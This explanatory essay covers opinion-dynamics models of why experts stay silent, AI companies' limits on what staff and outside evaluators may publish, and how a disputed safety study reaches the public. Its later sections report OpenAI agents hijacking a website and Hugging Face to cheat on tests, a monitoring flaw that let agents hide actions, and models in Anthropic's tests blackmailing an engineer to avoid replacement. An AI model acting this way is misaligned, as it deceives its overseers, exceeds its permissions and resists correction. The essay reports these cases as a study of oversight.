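A spiral of silence can hide a majority as well as a minority. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately reject a view but go along with it in public, because each wrongly believes that most of the others accept it. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* gives the example of company directors who doubted their firm's strategy but kept quiet. Their firms stuck with failing strategies for longer than the directors individually thought wise. To find out whether an AI company has the same problem, a pollster would have to ask its staff both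 what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

Dissenters can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can complain and try to change it, which he called *voice*, or leave, which he called *exit*. If the people who care most leave first, the organisation loses those who would have complained loudest. Some people do both, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic and published his reasons.

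### Averaging the opinions one hears

The simplest standard model of how opinions spread began as a procedure for experts. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), the statistician Morris DeGroot wanted a way for a panel to merge its members' probability estimates. Each expert repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and those of the colleagues they trust, without needing to know what the whole panel thinks.

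An opinion in the DeGroot model is a number from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) about a statement such as "AI is a threat to humanity". If *x* is the listener's opinion, *yⱼ* the opinion of contact *j* and *wⱼ* the weight the listener gives that contact, then

new *x* = *x* + Σ *wⱼ* (*yⱼ* − *x*).

Each contact pulls the listener towards that contact's opinion, and the pull is stronger when the listener gives the contact more weight or their opinions are further apart. Everyone ends up with the same opinion if influence can travel from any person to any other, directly or through a chain, and the network doesn't keep opinions circulating in a repeating cycle. Two people who each adopt the other's opinion completely, for example, would swap opinions forever.

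People do seem to learn roughly this way, though not all of them. For *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri ran laboratory experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at a Mexican university. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned by Bayes' rule instead of averaging. Averaging also leads to the double counting that Enke and Zimmermann found in Bonn.

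### When listeners forget the silent, and when they remember

In DeGroot's model, everyone states their opinion in every round. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks*, built two versions of the model in which people who feel outnumbered stop talking.

In the version without memory, listeners ignore anyone who is silent. If *sⱼ* is 1 when contact *j* speaks and 0 when they don't, then

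new *x* = *x* + Σ *wⱼ sⱼ* (*yⱼ* − *x*).

In the version with memory, listeners go on using the last opinion that each contact stated publicly, *pⱼ*, however old it is:

new *x* = *x* + Σ *wⱼ* (*pⱼ* − *x*).

Both versions have a similar rule for silence. Each person speaks in the next round only if the share of their contacts who agree with them is at least their threshold, such as one half. A contact counts as agreeing if the two opinions differ by no more than the person's tolerance. The version without memory counts only contacts who are currently speaking, while the version with memory counts all contacts, using each one's last public opinion.

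For example, a listener whose opinion is 0.5 gives a weight of 0.4 to their own opinion and 0.3 to each of two experts, a worried one at 0.9 and an unworried one at 0.1. If both experts speak, the listener's opinion stays at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If the worried expert falls silent and the listener forgets them, only the unworried expert still influences the listener, who moves to 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.38. In effect, the silent expert's weight goes to the listener's own opinion, which makes the change smaller. A listener who divided that weight in proportion between themselves and the remaining expert would move to 0.33. If the worried expert stays silent and the unworried expert stays at 0.1, the listener keeps moving toward 0.1 and reaches 0.17 after five rounds.

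A listener who remembers the worried expert's last statement stays at 0.5 while the expert is silent, even if the expert has since moved to 0.3. If the expert had announced the change, the listener would have moved to 0.32.

Dissent therefore seems to vanish when audiences forget dissenters' past statements, but it stays visible and goes out of date when they remember them. Real audiences probably do some of both, since old interviews with AI researchers stay online but news coverage favours recent ones. AI has advanced so quickly that an old statement may not reflect what its author thinks now.

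### Whether the group ends up agreeing

Aranda and colleagues worked out when people in each version are certain to reach the same private opinion.

| | What a silent person contributes | If everyone listens to everyone (three or more people) | In other connected networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | Nobody is ever silent | Agreement is certain | Agreement is certain under the two conditions above |
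| Without memory | Nothing | Agreement is certain | Agreement may fail |
| With memory | Their last public opinion | Agreement may fail | Agreement may fail |

Agreement is certain in the top middle cases because somebody always speaks up eventually. Without memory, if everybody falls silent, nobody hears opposition, so everybody speaks in the next round. Since everyone listens to everyone, each statement pulls the whole group together, and the gap between the two most extreme opinions keeps shrinking by at least a fixed proportion until it closes.

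In a sparser network, one person's silence can prevent agreement. In one of the paper's examples, five people start with opinions of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0, and the person at 0.5 is the only link between the pair above and the pair below. Nobody is close enough to count as agreeing with this person, who falls silent permanently after the first round. Each pair then settles on its own opinion. A researcher with moderate views who talks to both a company's safety team and its product team could be in the same position.

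Even a group in which everyone listens to everyone can end up divided if people remember what others said before falling silent. Suppose four people start with opinions of 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0. Each disagrees with two of the other three, so all four fall silent at once. Each then keeps adjusting their private opinion to the others' opening statements, which nobody updates, and they settle on four different opinions. With other weights and tolerances, their private opinions converge, but no one finds out. This is an extreme form of pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone agrees but believes the group is divided.

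The two versions differed more sharply in large simulations. Aranda and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,024 times, on networks of four to about two million people. With memory, everyone agreed in only one run, at one setting, in networks of 512 people, and never in larger networks. Without memory, everyone agreed in every run once each person had at least three or four contacts. The researchers have not yet tested either version on a real social network.

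A group can come to agree on a view that only a minority held at the start. In another of the paper's examples, six people start with opinions between 0.05 and 0.3, and two start at 0.85 and 1.0. The six have no contact with one another, but they all hear the two, who speak more often because they have much wider tolerances. The six stay silent most of the time and drift towards the pair's view, which they hold by the time they speak again.

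### How a minority can dominate the conversation

In Aranda's models, silence changes what people think. In *The dynamics of opinion expression*, Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019) kept every opinion fixed and let only the willingness to speak change, so any change in apparent consensus occurs without anyone changing their mind.

Their model divides people into two camps. A person speaks if the share of their contacts who speak in agreement exceeds the share who speak against them by more than a threshold, which represents the burden of speaking, such as effort or trouble. Contacts they are in closer touch with count for more.

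Take a field of 100 researchers, 30 worried and 70 unworried, all equally in touch, with a cost of 0.1. A worried researcher has 29 contacts who agree and 70 who disagree. If everyone spoke, the worried researcher would hear about 29% agreement and 71% disagreement, and would stop speaking. But if the unworried were silent, 29% would be well above the cost and the worried would speak freely. So there are two stable outcomes in which only one camp talks, and an observer could conclude either that everyone is worried or that nobody is. (Complete silence is also stable, because nobody wants to be the only one to speak.)

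Gaisbauer and colleagues then examine which outcome is likely by modeling people who learn by trial and error from the reactions they get. The important quantity is a camp's *cohesion*, which is its members' contact with people who agree divided by their contact with people who disagree. The worried researchers' cohesion is 29 ÷ 70, or 0.41, and the unworried researchers' is 69 ÷ 30, or 2.3. In the model, a camp with cohesion below about 0.5 always fell silent when it faced one at 2.36, so the 30 worried researchers would probably go quiet.

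The worried can avoid this by talking to one another more. Both camps can speak at once only if each has a cohesion above 1.22, and the worried reach that if they are about three times as closely in touch with each other as with the unworried. If they are roughly ten times as closely in touch, the model no longer has a stable outcome in which they are silent. The worried minority can dominate if the unworried 70 are also scattered, for example among companies and departments where hardly anyone discusses the subject. Gaisbauer and colleagues point out that this can happen without help from the mass media.

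A very small minority can't keep speaking alongside the majority, however close-knit it is. In one setting with weak contact between the camps, this was true of any minority below 22%.

The penalty for speaking also matters, especially if it differs between the camps. If two camps were equally cohesive and one faced a penalty of 0.1, it could silence the other completely once the other's penalty passed about 0.4. A non-disparagement agreement creates this kind of imbalance because it raises the penalty only for critics. The penalty can also be negative, when people feel a duty to speak, and a camp with enough such people never falls silent.

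Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, studied where cohesion comes from by applying the same rules for speaking to networks in which people prefer contacts who agree with them and often meet new contacts through existing ones, as on platforms that suggest friends of friends. A moderate amount of this clustering helped the minority by surrounding its members with supporters. Too much hurt the minority, because the majority also clustered and could form a dense core with the minority scattered around its edge.

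They also found that once a camp had gone quiet, restoring the conditions under which it used to speak was often not enough to get it to speak again, because its members had learned to expect hostile reactions. If AI researchers behave like this, a company that lifted a restriction on criticism might hear little criticism for some time, and could mistake the quiet for contentment. The effect was weaker in simulations of individual people than in the averaged equations. The equations also predicted an outcome in which both camps speak, but it never appeared in some of the simulations because real networks are too irregular to sustain it.

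A few well-connected people who always speak their minds can lead many others to fall silent. In *Modelling Opinion Misperception and the Emergence of Silence in Online Social System*, Vilone and Polizzi (2023) simulated 5,000 people on a network like Twitter's, where a few accounts have very many contacts. A small minority, called "contrarians", always said what they thought. Between 55% and 60% of the population fell silent, and nearly all of the silent people disagreed with the contrarians. This happened whether the contrarians were numerous and obscure or few and well connected. When contrarians made up only about 0.3% of the population, each silenced about 150 people, many of whom had no direct contact with any contrarian.

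Most people in the majority went quiet without changing sides. Among those still speaking, contrarians outnumbered the majority only when they made up more than 30% of the population. This result depends heavily on how much influence the researchers gave to well-connected people, but it offers one explanation of how a field full of moderate opinions can look like a quarrel between a few famous people.

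### What staff turnover does

The same 100 researchers could all work for one company. Fifteen of the 30 worried ones resign, and the company replaces them from a pool in which 10% are worried. On average, 1.5 of the newcomers are worried, so the number of worried staff is now

30 − 15 + 1.5 = 16.5.

The share of worried staff has almost halved, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who polled the company before and after the departures might conclude that its researchers had seen reassuring evidence. A poll of the whole field would show no change if it still reached the people who left.

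Most of the drop occurs because everyone who resigned was worried. If 15 people chosen at random had resigned instead, about 4.5 of them would have been worried, and the company would have ended up with 27 worried researchers. Hiring from a less worried pool therefore accounts for 3 points of the 13.5-point fall, and the pattern of resignations accounts for the other 10.5. If half of the remaining worried staff left each year and the company replaced them from the same pool, the number of worried researchers would fall to about 9 after the second year and 5 after the third.

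Turnover also makes it harder for the worried researchers who stay to speak up. In Gaisbauer's model, 30 worried researchers could keep voicing their concerns if they were three times as closely in touch with one another as with their other colleagues. If only 16 or 17 were left, they would have to be between six and seven times as closely in touch. Otherwise, they might fall silent too, and the company would look unanimous even though a sixth of its researchers were still worried.

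However, people who leave a group can continue to influence it. *Opinion formation in an open system and the spiral of silence* (Gawroński, Nawojczyk and Kułakowski, 2018) simulated small groups whose members leave in the order they joined. Each member has a fixed opinion and a fixed amount of charisma, and is more likely to speak when their opinion is close to what the group seems to think. The researchers waited for an unusually charismatic member, the "leader", to join, then ran the simulation twice from that point, giving the leader opposite opinions. They considered the leader to still have influence for as long as the two runs differed.

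In most cases the difference lasted at least twice as long as the leader's stay, so it outlasted everyone who had met the leader. While present, the leader had made some opinions seem normal. Newcomers who shared those opinions spoke up, which made the opinions seem normal to the next newcomers. When the researchers removed the spiral by making everyone equally likely to speak, whatever the group seemed to think, the leader's influence never outlasted their stay.

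If this is right, the effect of a departure depends on what the person did beforehand. A group might keep raising concerns after losing a respected safety researcher who had spent years making that normal, and concerns could likewise stay unwelcome after the departure of a founder who had made them so. But this may not hold in companies, because the simulated groups had only four or ten members who all heard one another, while a company has bosses, written policies and other things that keep a culture going.

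### Leaving quietly and leaving with a statement

Whether an expert resigns without explanation or with a frank statement, the company's remaining staff are the same, but outsiders learn different things. If the expert gives no explanation, outsiders have only the expert's last public opinion, if they remember it, and that may have been diplomatic. In the earlier example, the worried expert's private opinion was 0.9. Suppose their last public remark before resigning was a cautious 0.3. A listener who remembered it would move from 0.5 to 0.32, and one who forgot the expert altogether would move to 0.38. If the expert left with a frank statement, the listener would stay at 0.5.

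Outsiders could also treat the resignation as evidence, but people resign for many reasons. Suppose that in one year 20% of the company's 30 worried researchers leave (six people), as do 10% of its 70 unworried ones (seven people). If none of them explains why, the chance that any particular leaver was worried is 6 in 13, or 46%. Only 30% of all the researchers were worried, so a resignation is some evidence of concern.

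If three of the six worried leavers publish their reasons, three worried and seven unworried people have left silently. The chance that a silent leaver was worried is then 30%, the same as for anyone on the staff. A silent exit therefore becomes weaker evidence of worry as more worried leavers explain why they left. If a contract stopped all six from explaining, the figure would go back up to 46%, but only outsiders who knew about the contract could draw the right conclusion.

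When departing researchers publicly explain why they left, people can instead overestimate how common dissent is. All three public statements in this example come from worried researchers, and a reader prone to selection neglect might take them as typical of the company, where seven in ten are unworried. The statements are good evidence that some researchers are worried and of what worries them, but poor evidence of how many are worried.

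A statement may also affect the colleagues who stay. Someone who thought they were alone learns that at least one other person agreed, which could break a spiral of silence. But they have also lost an ally at the company, and they may see how it treats its critics.

### How strong the effect is in real life

In the models, people fall silent as soon as they feel outnumbered, but real people are less predictable. In *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

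The correlation of 0.10 between perceived support and willingness to speak is reliable but small, with perceived support accounting for about 1% of the variation. If half of all people spoke up, that would mean roughly 55% of those who felt supported and 45% of those who did not feel supported. The relationship was no weaker online than offline.

The correlation was much stronger, at 0.34 (67% against 33% by the same rough conversion), when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they had direct experience of. AI researchers discussing AI risk with close colleagues are in a somewhat similar position, since they know one another and work on the subject every day. But the larger figure in the meta-analysis is for private relationships, not workplaces, so it may not apply to them.

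In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) collected 439 survey responses from members of twelve political forums on Reddit. They asked about topics that members considered acceptable to discuss but likely to cause disagreement. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. They were more willing to post in forums they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more content.

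If AI researchers behaved the same way, 30 worried ones among 100 would produce about eight public statements and the 70 unworried ones about 39. The worried researchers would then appear to be 18% of the field instead of 30%. Zhao and colleagues found a distortion of about this size on one large forum, where 59% of active members were liberal but 74% of the shared links leaned liberal. A gap that size would appear if the minority posted at half the majority's rate, though the close match may be a coincidence, because other factors also affect what people share.

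By the same figures, about 44% of people who feel supported also stay silent. An outsider therefore can't assume that a silent expert is a frightened dissenter, since many people don't want to post.

Silence can distort the apparent balance of opinion without the distortion continuing to grow. Gawroński and colleagues show in a simplified version of their model that a perceived lead grows only if it produces an even larger lead in what people say next. In the example, worried researchers make up 30% of the field but appear to make up 18%. Their apparent share falls further only if seeing the 18% figure makes them quieter still. If being in the minority makes them equally quiet whatever the minority's size, their apparent share stays at 18%.

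Testing for a spiral of silence requires following the same people over time, which few researchers have done. Matthes, in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, surveyed people three times about unemployment and compared changes in how popular they thought their opinion was with changes in how openly they expressed it. The results supported the theory, but the study covered only one topic, and unemployment is much more familiar than the behaviour of future AI systems.

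Inside a company, people may stay silent mainly for reasons other than fear of being outnumbered. Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Silence Golden*, combined 168 samples totaling 63,134 employees and found that silence at work was related to both employees' leaders and their own personalities. A researcher who is sure that most colleagues share their concerns may still say nothing if the person who decides their promotion doesn't share them.

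## What AI companies allow their researchers to say and publish

Written rules, managers and colleagues all limit what researchers at frontier labs can tell the public. Their contracts may forbid criticism of the company, and confidentiality policies cover much of what they know. Managers decide which studies to release, and the company chooses when to announce that something has gone wrong. Outside evaluators work on terms negotiated with the company. Companies justify most of these restrictions by the need to protect trade secrets, security or users' privacy, which can be a genuine reason or an excuse.

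### Contracts that forbid criticism

A *non-disparagement agreement* bars someone from criticising a present or former employer, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign these agreements until 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one and told the news site Vox about it.

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain were bound for life by a similar ban. The newspaper had read one contract and interviewed two current employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The clause had become public on 21 October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries and that in principle she could never criticise the company. The same day Andreas Kirsch,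 a senior researcher who had also quit over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Other staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording.

Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer extend the ban beyond employment. Existing contracts have not changed, and employees want Google to remove the clause from those too. In the statement quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, the spokesperson did not explain why Google had included the clause, but said Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

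The clause exists, but it is harder to tell what it has kept people from saying. Liguori and Kirsch both ignored it, and they had left over military contracts, not the danger of losing control of AI. One employee told the Post that even an unenforceable ban intimidates people. That is plausible, but neither news account identifies a specific warning that the clause prevented.

Researchers who are barred from criticising Google can still give frank opinions about AI in general. Neel Nanda did not criticise Google DeepMind when he gave Palisade Research his estimate of the chance of extinction, but he would have if he had added that the company tests its models carelessly. Outsiders who know about the clause should therefore infer very little when a former DeepMind researcher doesn't complain about the company.

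### Confidentiality and the three dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules restrict information more than opinions. In posts collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's safety researchers were blunt about their views. Mikita Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang and 1,385 others, who she guessed were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Readers could learn from these posts what the researchers believed, but not the confidential evidence behind it.

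OpenAI dismissed all three researchers around the beginning of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides. The company had been looking for the source of a story about the design of its latest model, which The Information, a technology news site, had published on 1 September. A week before the dismissals, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had been exchanging disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. The three had been pressing for AI designs that let people keep reading a model's written reasoning.

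OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement quoted by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

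The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Korbak, whom OpenAI had assigned to work with outside investigators, says the company told him he had breached its trust by using unapproved channels. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

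Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

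OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes. He also accepts that an employer with good grounds for a dismissal may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain them. An employer that fired people on a pretext would stay quiet too, so the lack of detail is weak evidence for either side.

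Other staff may become more cautious whichever account is true. Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it would be surprising if the dismissals had made nobody at OpenAI more cautious. In a letter to the board, the three asked the company to set out exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would help even if the dismissals were justified, because people who are unsure what is allowed tend to avoid some things that are.

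### Research that a company would rather not publish

When a company reviews a study before publication, it can check for trade secrets, users' private data, and details that would help someone misuse a model. It can also hold the study back because the results look bad.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, the magazine cited four sources and reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In his farewell message, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

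OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Shortly after Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff on Slack that he was not against discussing hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was "an actor in the world", so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes, and it should build solutions as well as publish research. His argument has little to do with secrets, security or privacy. It is a poor reason to delay an estimate of job losses, though a decent one for publishing a retraining scheme alongside it.

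Cunningham's departure and Kwon's message are well documented. The claim that OpenAI held back unfavourable findings rests mainly on anonymous sources, and Landymore mentions no finished study that the company blocked. OpenAI wouldn't have needed to block one if managers steered researchers towards other questions. Readers who treat silence as bad news have to notice that something is missing, which they can't do if nobody carried out the study.

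Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a similar complaint before Cunningham did. After leaving in 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which had included a group working on economics. Two similar complaints a year apart are more persuasive than one, but both come from people who left, and researchers who are content with the review process have little reason to write about it.

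Outside economists can look for job losses in public statistics, but they depend on OpenAI for data on how people use ChatGPT, and the company decides what to release. In September 2025, OpenAI published a study of how people around the world use the product, led by Aaron Chatterji, who oversees its economic research. According to Landymore, the study presented this use as proof of economic value. An economist who had worked with OpenAI told Wired anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its technology.

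### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators might be able to report what employees can't, but only from what the company lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

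Evaluators also have to negotiate what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies were reportedly worried that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to a rival.

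Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The contract is firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts, though it doesn't show how often companies refuse consent.

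Ten days later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced terms for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of the models). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may dispute these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

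The exception for architecture may matter most. Anthropic says information about architecture has a high risk of leaking, and a rival could use it. But a model's design can also affect how easy it is to monitor, which was the researchers' concern at OpenAI. A person familiar with past dealings between labs and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk leads to arguments and redactions.

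OpenAI has agreed to different terms for different projects. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR said OpenAI redacted some findings. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

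The published summary described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, so companies evidently do release some bad news. Readers of the summary still can't tell whether the other findings were better or worse.

METR had more freedom in another project that summer, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The table compares these terms with some others.

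| Evaluation | What the company can keep back | What the evaluator can say about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Passages it redacts | Whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring test | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
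| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, and staff remarks it won't confirm | How these gaps limit the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrowly defined details | That it disagrees with a redaction |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole report, since publication needs approval | Whatever Anthropic approves |

SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

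Evaluators who saw the hidden material have sometimes vouched for the redactions. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had left out, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging their developers' work, and found the redactions justified on balance. These judgements are reassuring only up to a point, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has some reason to soften its criticism. However, METR's reports on OpenAI in 2026 suggest that it isn't easily intimidated.

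On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The projects are short and the evaluators can't read Slack. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three dismissed researchers also objected. OpenAI says that the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made to the US government in September.

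One of Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. But if an employee privately tells Apollo that the safety tests are inadequate, the public may not hear of it unless OpenAI confirms it. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since it stops rumours from being reported as findings. It works badly for opinions, though, because a company can't easily confirm them and an outsider can't check them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would at least let people speak without a manager present.

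### When the public hears about an incident

Companies often have good reasons to delay disclosing an incident. They need time to find out what happened, and describing a security flaw before fixing it can help attackers. The monitoring test at OpenAI ended on 11 August, and METR's *Updates* (2026) dates the public report to 22 October, ten weeks later. By then OpenAI had told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, though the evaluators had not verified this.

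The press sometimes reports an incident before the AI company discloses it publicly. In early September 2026 Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a communally edited German website earlier in the year, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). The agents had used the site as a base for cheating in tests and other misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged a need for more transparency. It may already have told the site's owners or a regulator privately, but the public did not learn of the episode until months after it happened.

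Companies sometimes disclose a problem late because they didn't understand what they were seeing. In its later post-mortem of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board as early as late May. OpenAI described some of the early signals as clear only with hindsight. That is believable, because a company running huge numbers of agents will see a lot of odd behaviour. It is also a convenient explanation, and outsiders would need the internal records from May to check it.

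Outsiders are most likely to find out about incidents that involve property the AI company doesn't own. Hugging Face and the German site had owners, users and server logs outside OpenAI's control. If agents misbehave entirely within a company's own systems, the public probably won't hear about it unless the company or one of its employees tells them.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws override some of these restrictions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is the most specific to AI. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from punishing those who do. Britain has no equivalent for AI, but section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer that would stop the worker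 from making a "protected disclosure".

| | SB 53 | Employment Rights Act 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Information that tends to show a crime, a legal breach, a danger to health and safety or certain other failures, if disclosure is in the public interest |
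| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the authority to act | Mainly the employer or a regulator, and the press only under stricter conditions |

Under SB 53, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The act does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, and it does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

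Whistleblower protections do not cover most of the recent disputes. SB 53 does not help an economist whose employer would rather not publish an estimate of job losses. It could protect an OpenAI safety researcher who raised a danger with an executive, if the researcher had reasonable cause to think the danger met the law's threshold. It would not protect the same researcher for discussing that danger on Signal with someone at another organisation, even if they carefully removed the company's secrets. In Britain, Google could not use its clause to stop an employee from making a protected disclosure about a dangerous product. But an employee who objects to lawful military contracts, or thinks the company is moving too fast, may have no specific failure to report.

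SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Hijacking a German website may not qualify.

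SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year. Readers will be able to learn that incidents occurred, but probably not which company's researchers knew about them.

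## How a disputed safety finding reaches the public

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models in a fictional office sometimes resorted to blackmail. Critics accept that the models did this but question what it implies about AI in ordinary use. Before a finding like this reaches newspaper readers, its authors summarise it, journalists choose what to keep, and other experts may comment. Its meaning can change at each step. Researchers have studied most of these steps, though mainly with news about health, climate and economics.

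### What Anthropic tested

The result first appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes the company's tests of the model. The testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The blogger Willison writes in *Agentic Misalignment* that this passage attracted a lot of media attention.

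In June Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. The models worked as email agents in simulated firms, with access to sensitive information and nobody checking what they sent. Fortune (2025) reported that the models would normally refuse harmful requests, but that some turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when they couldn't reach their goals ethically. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models almost always behaved harmlessly.

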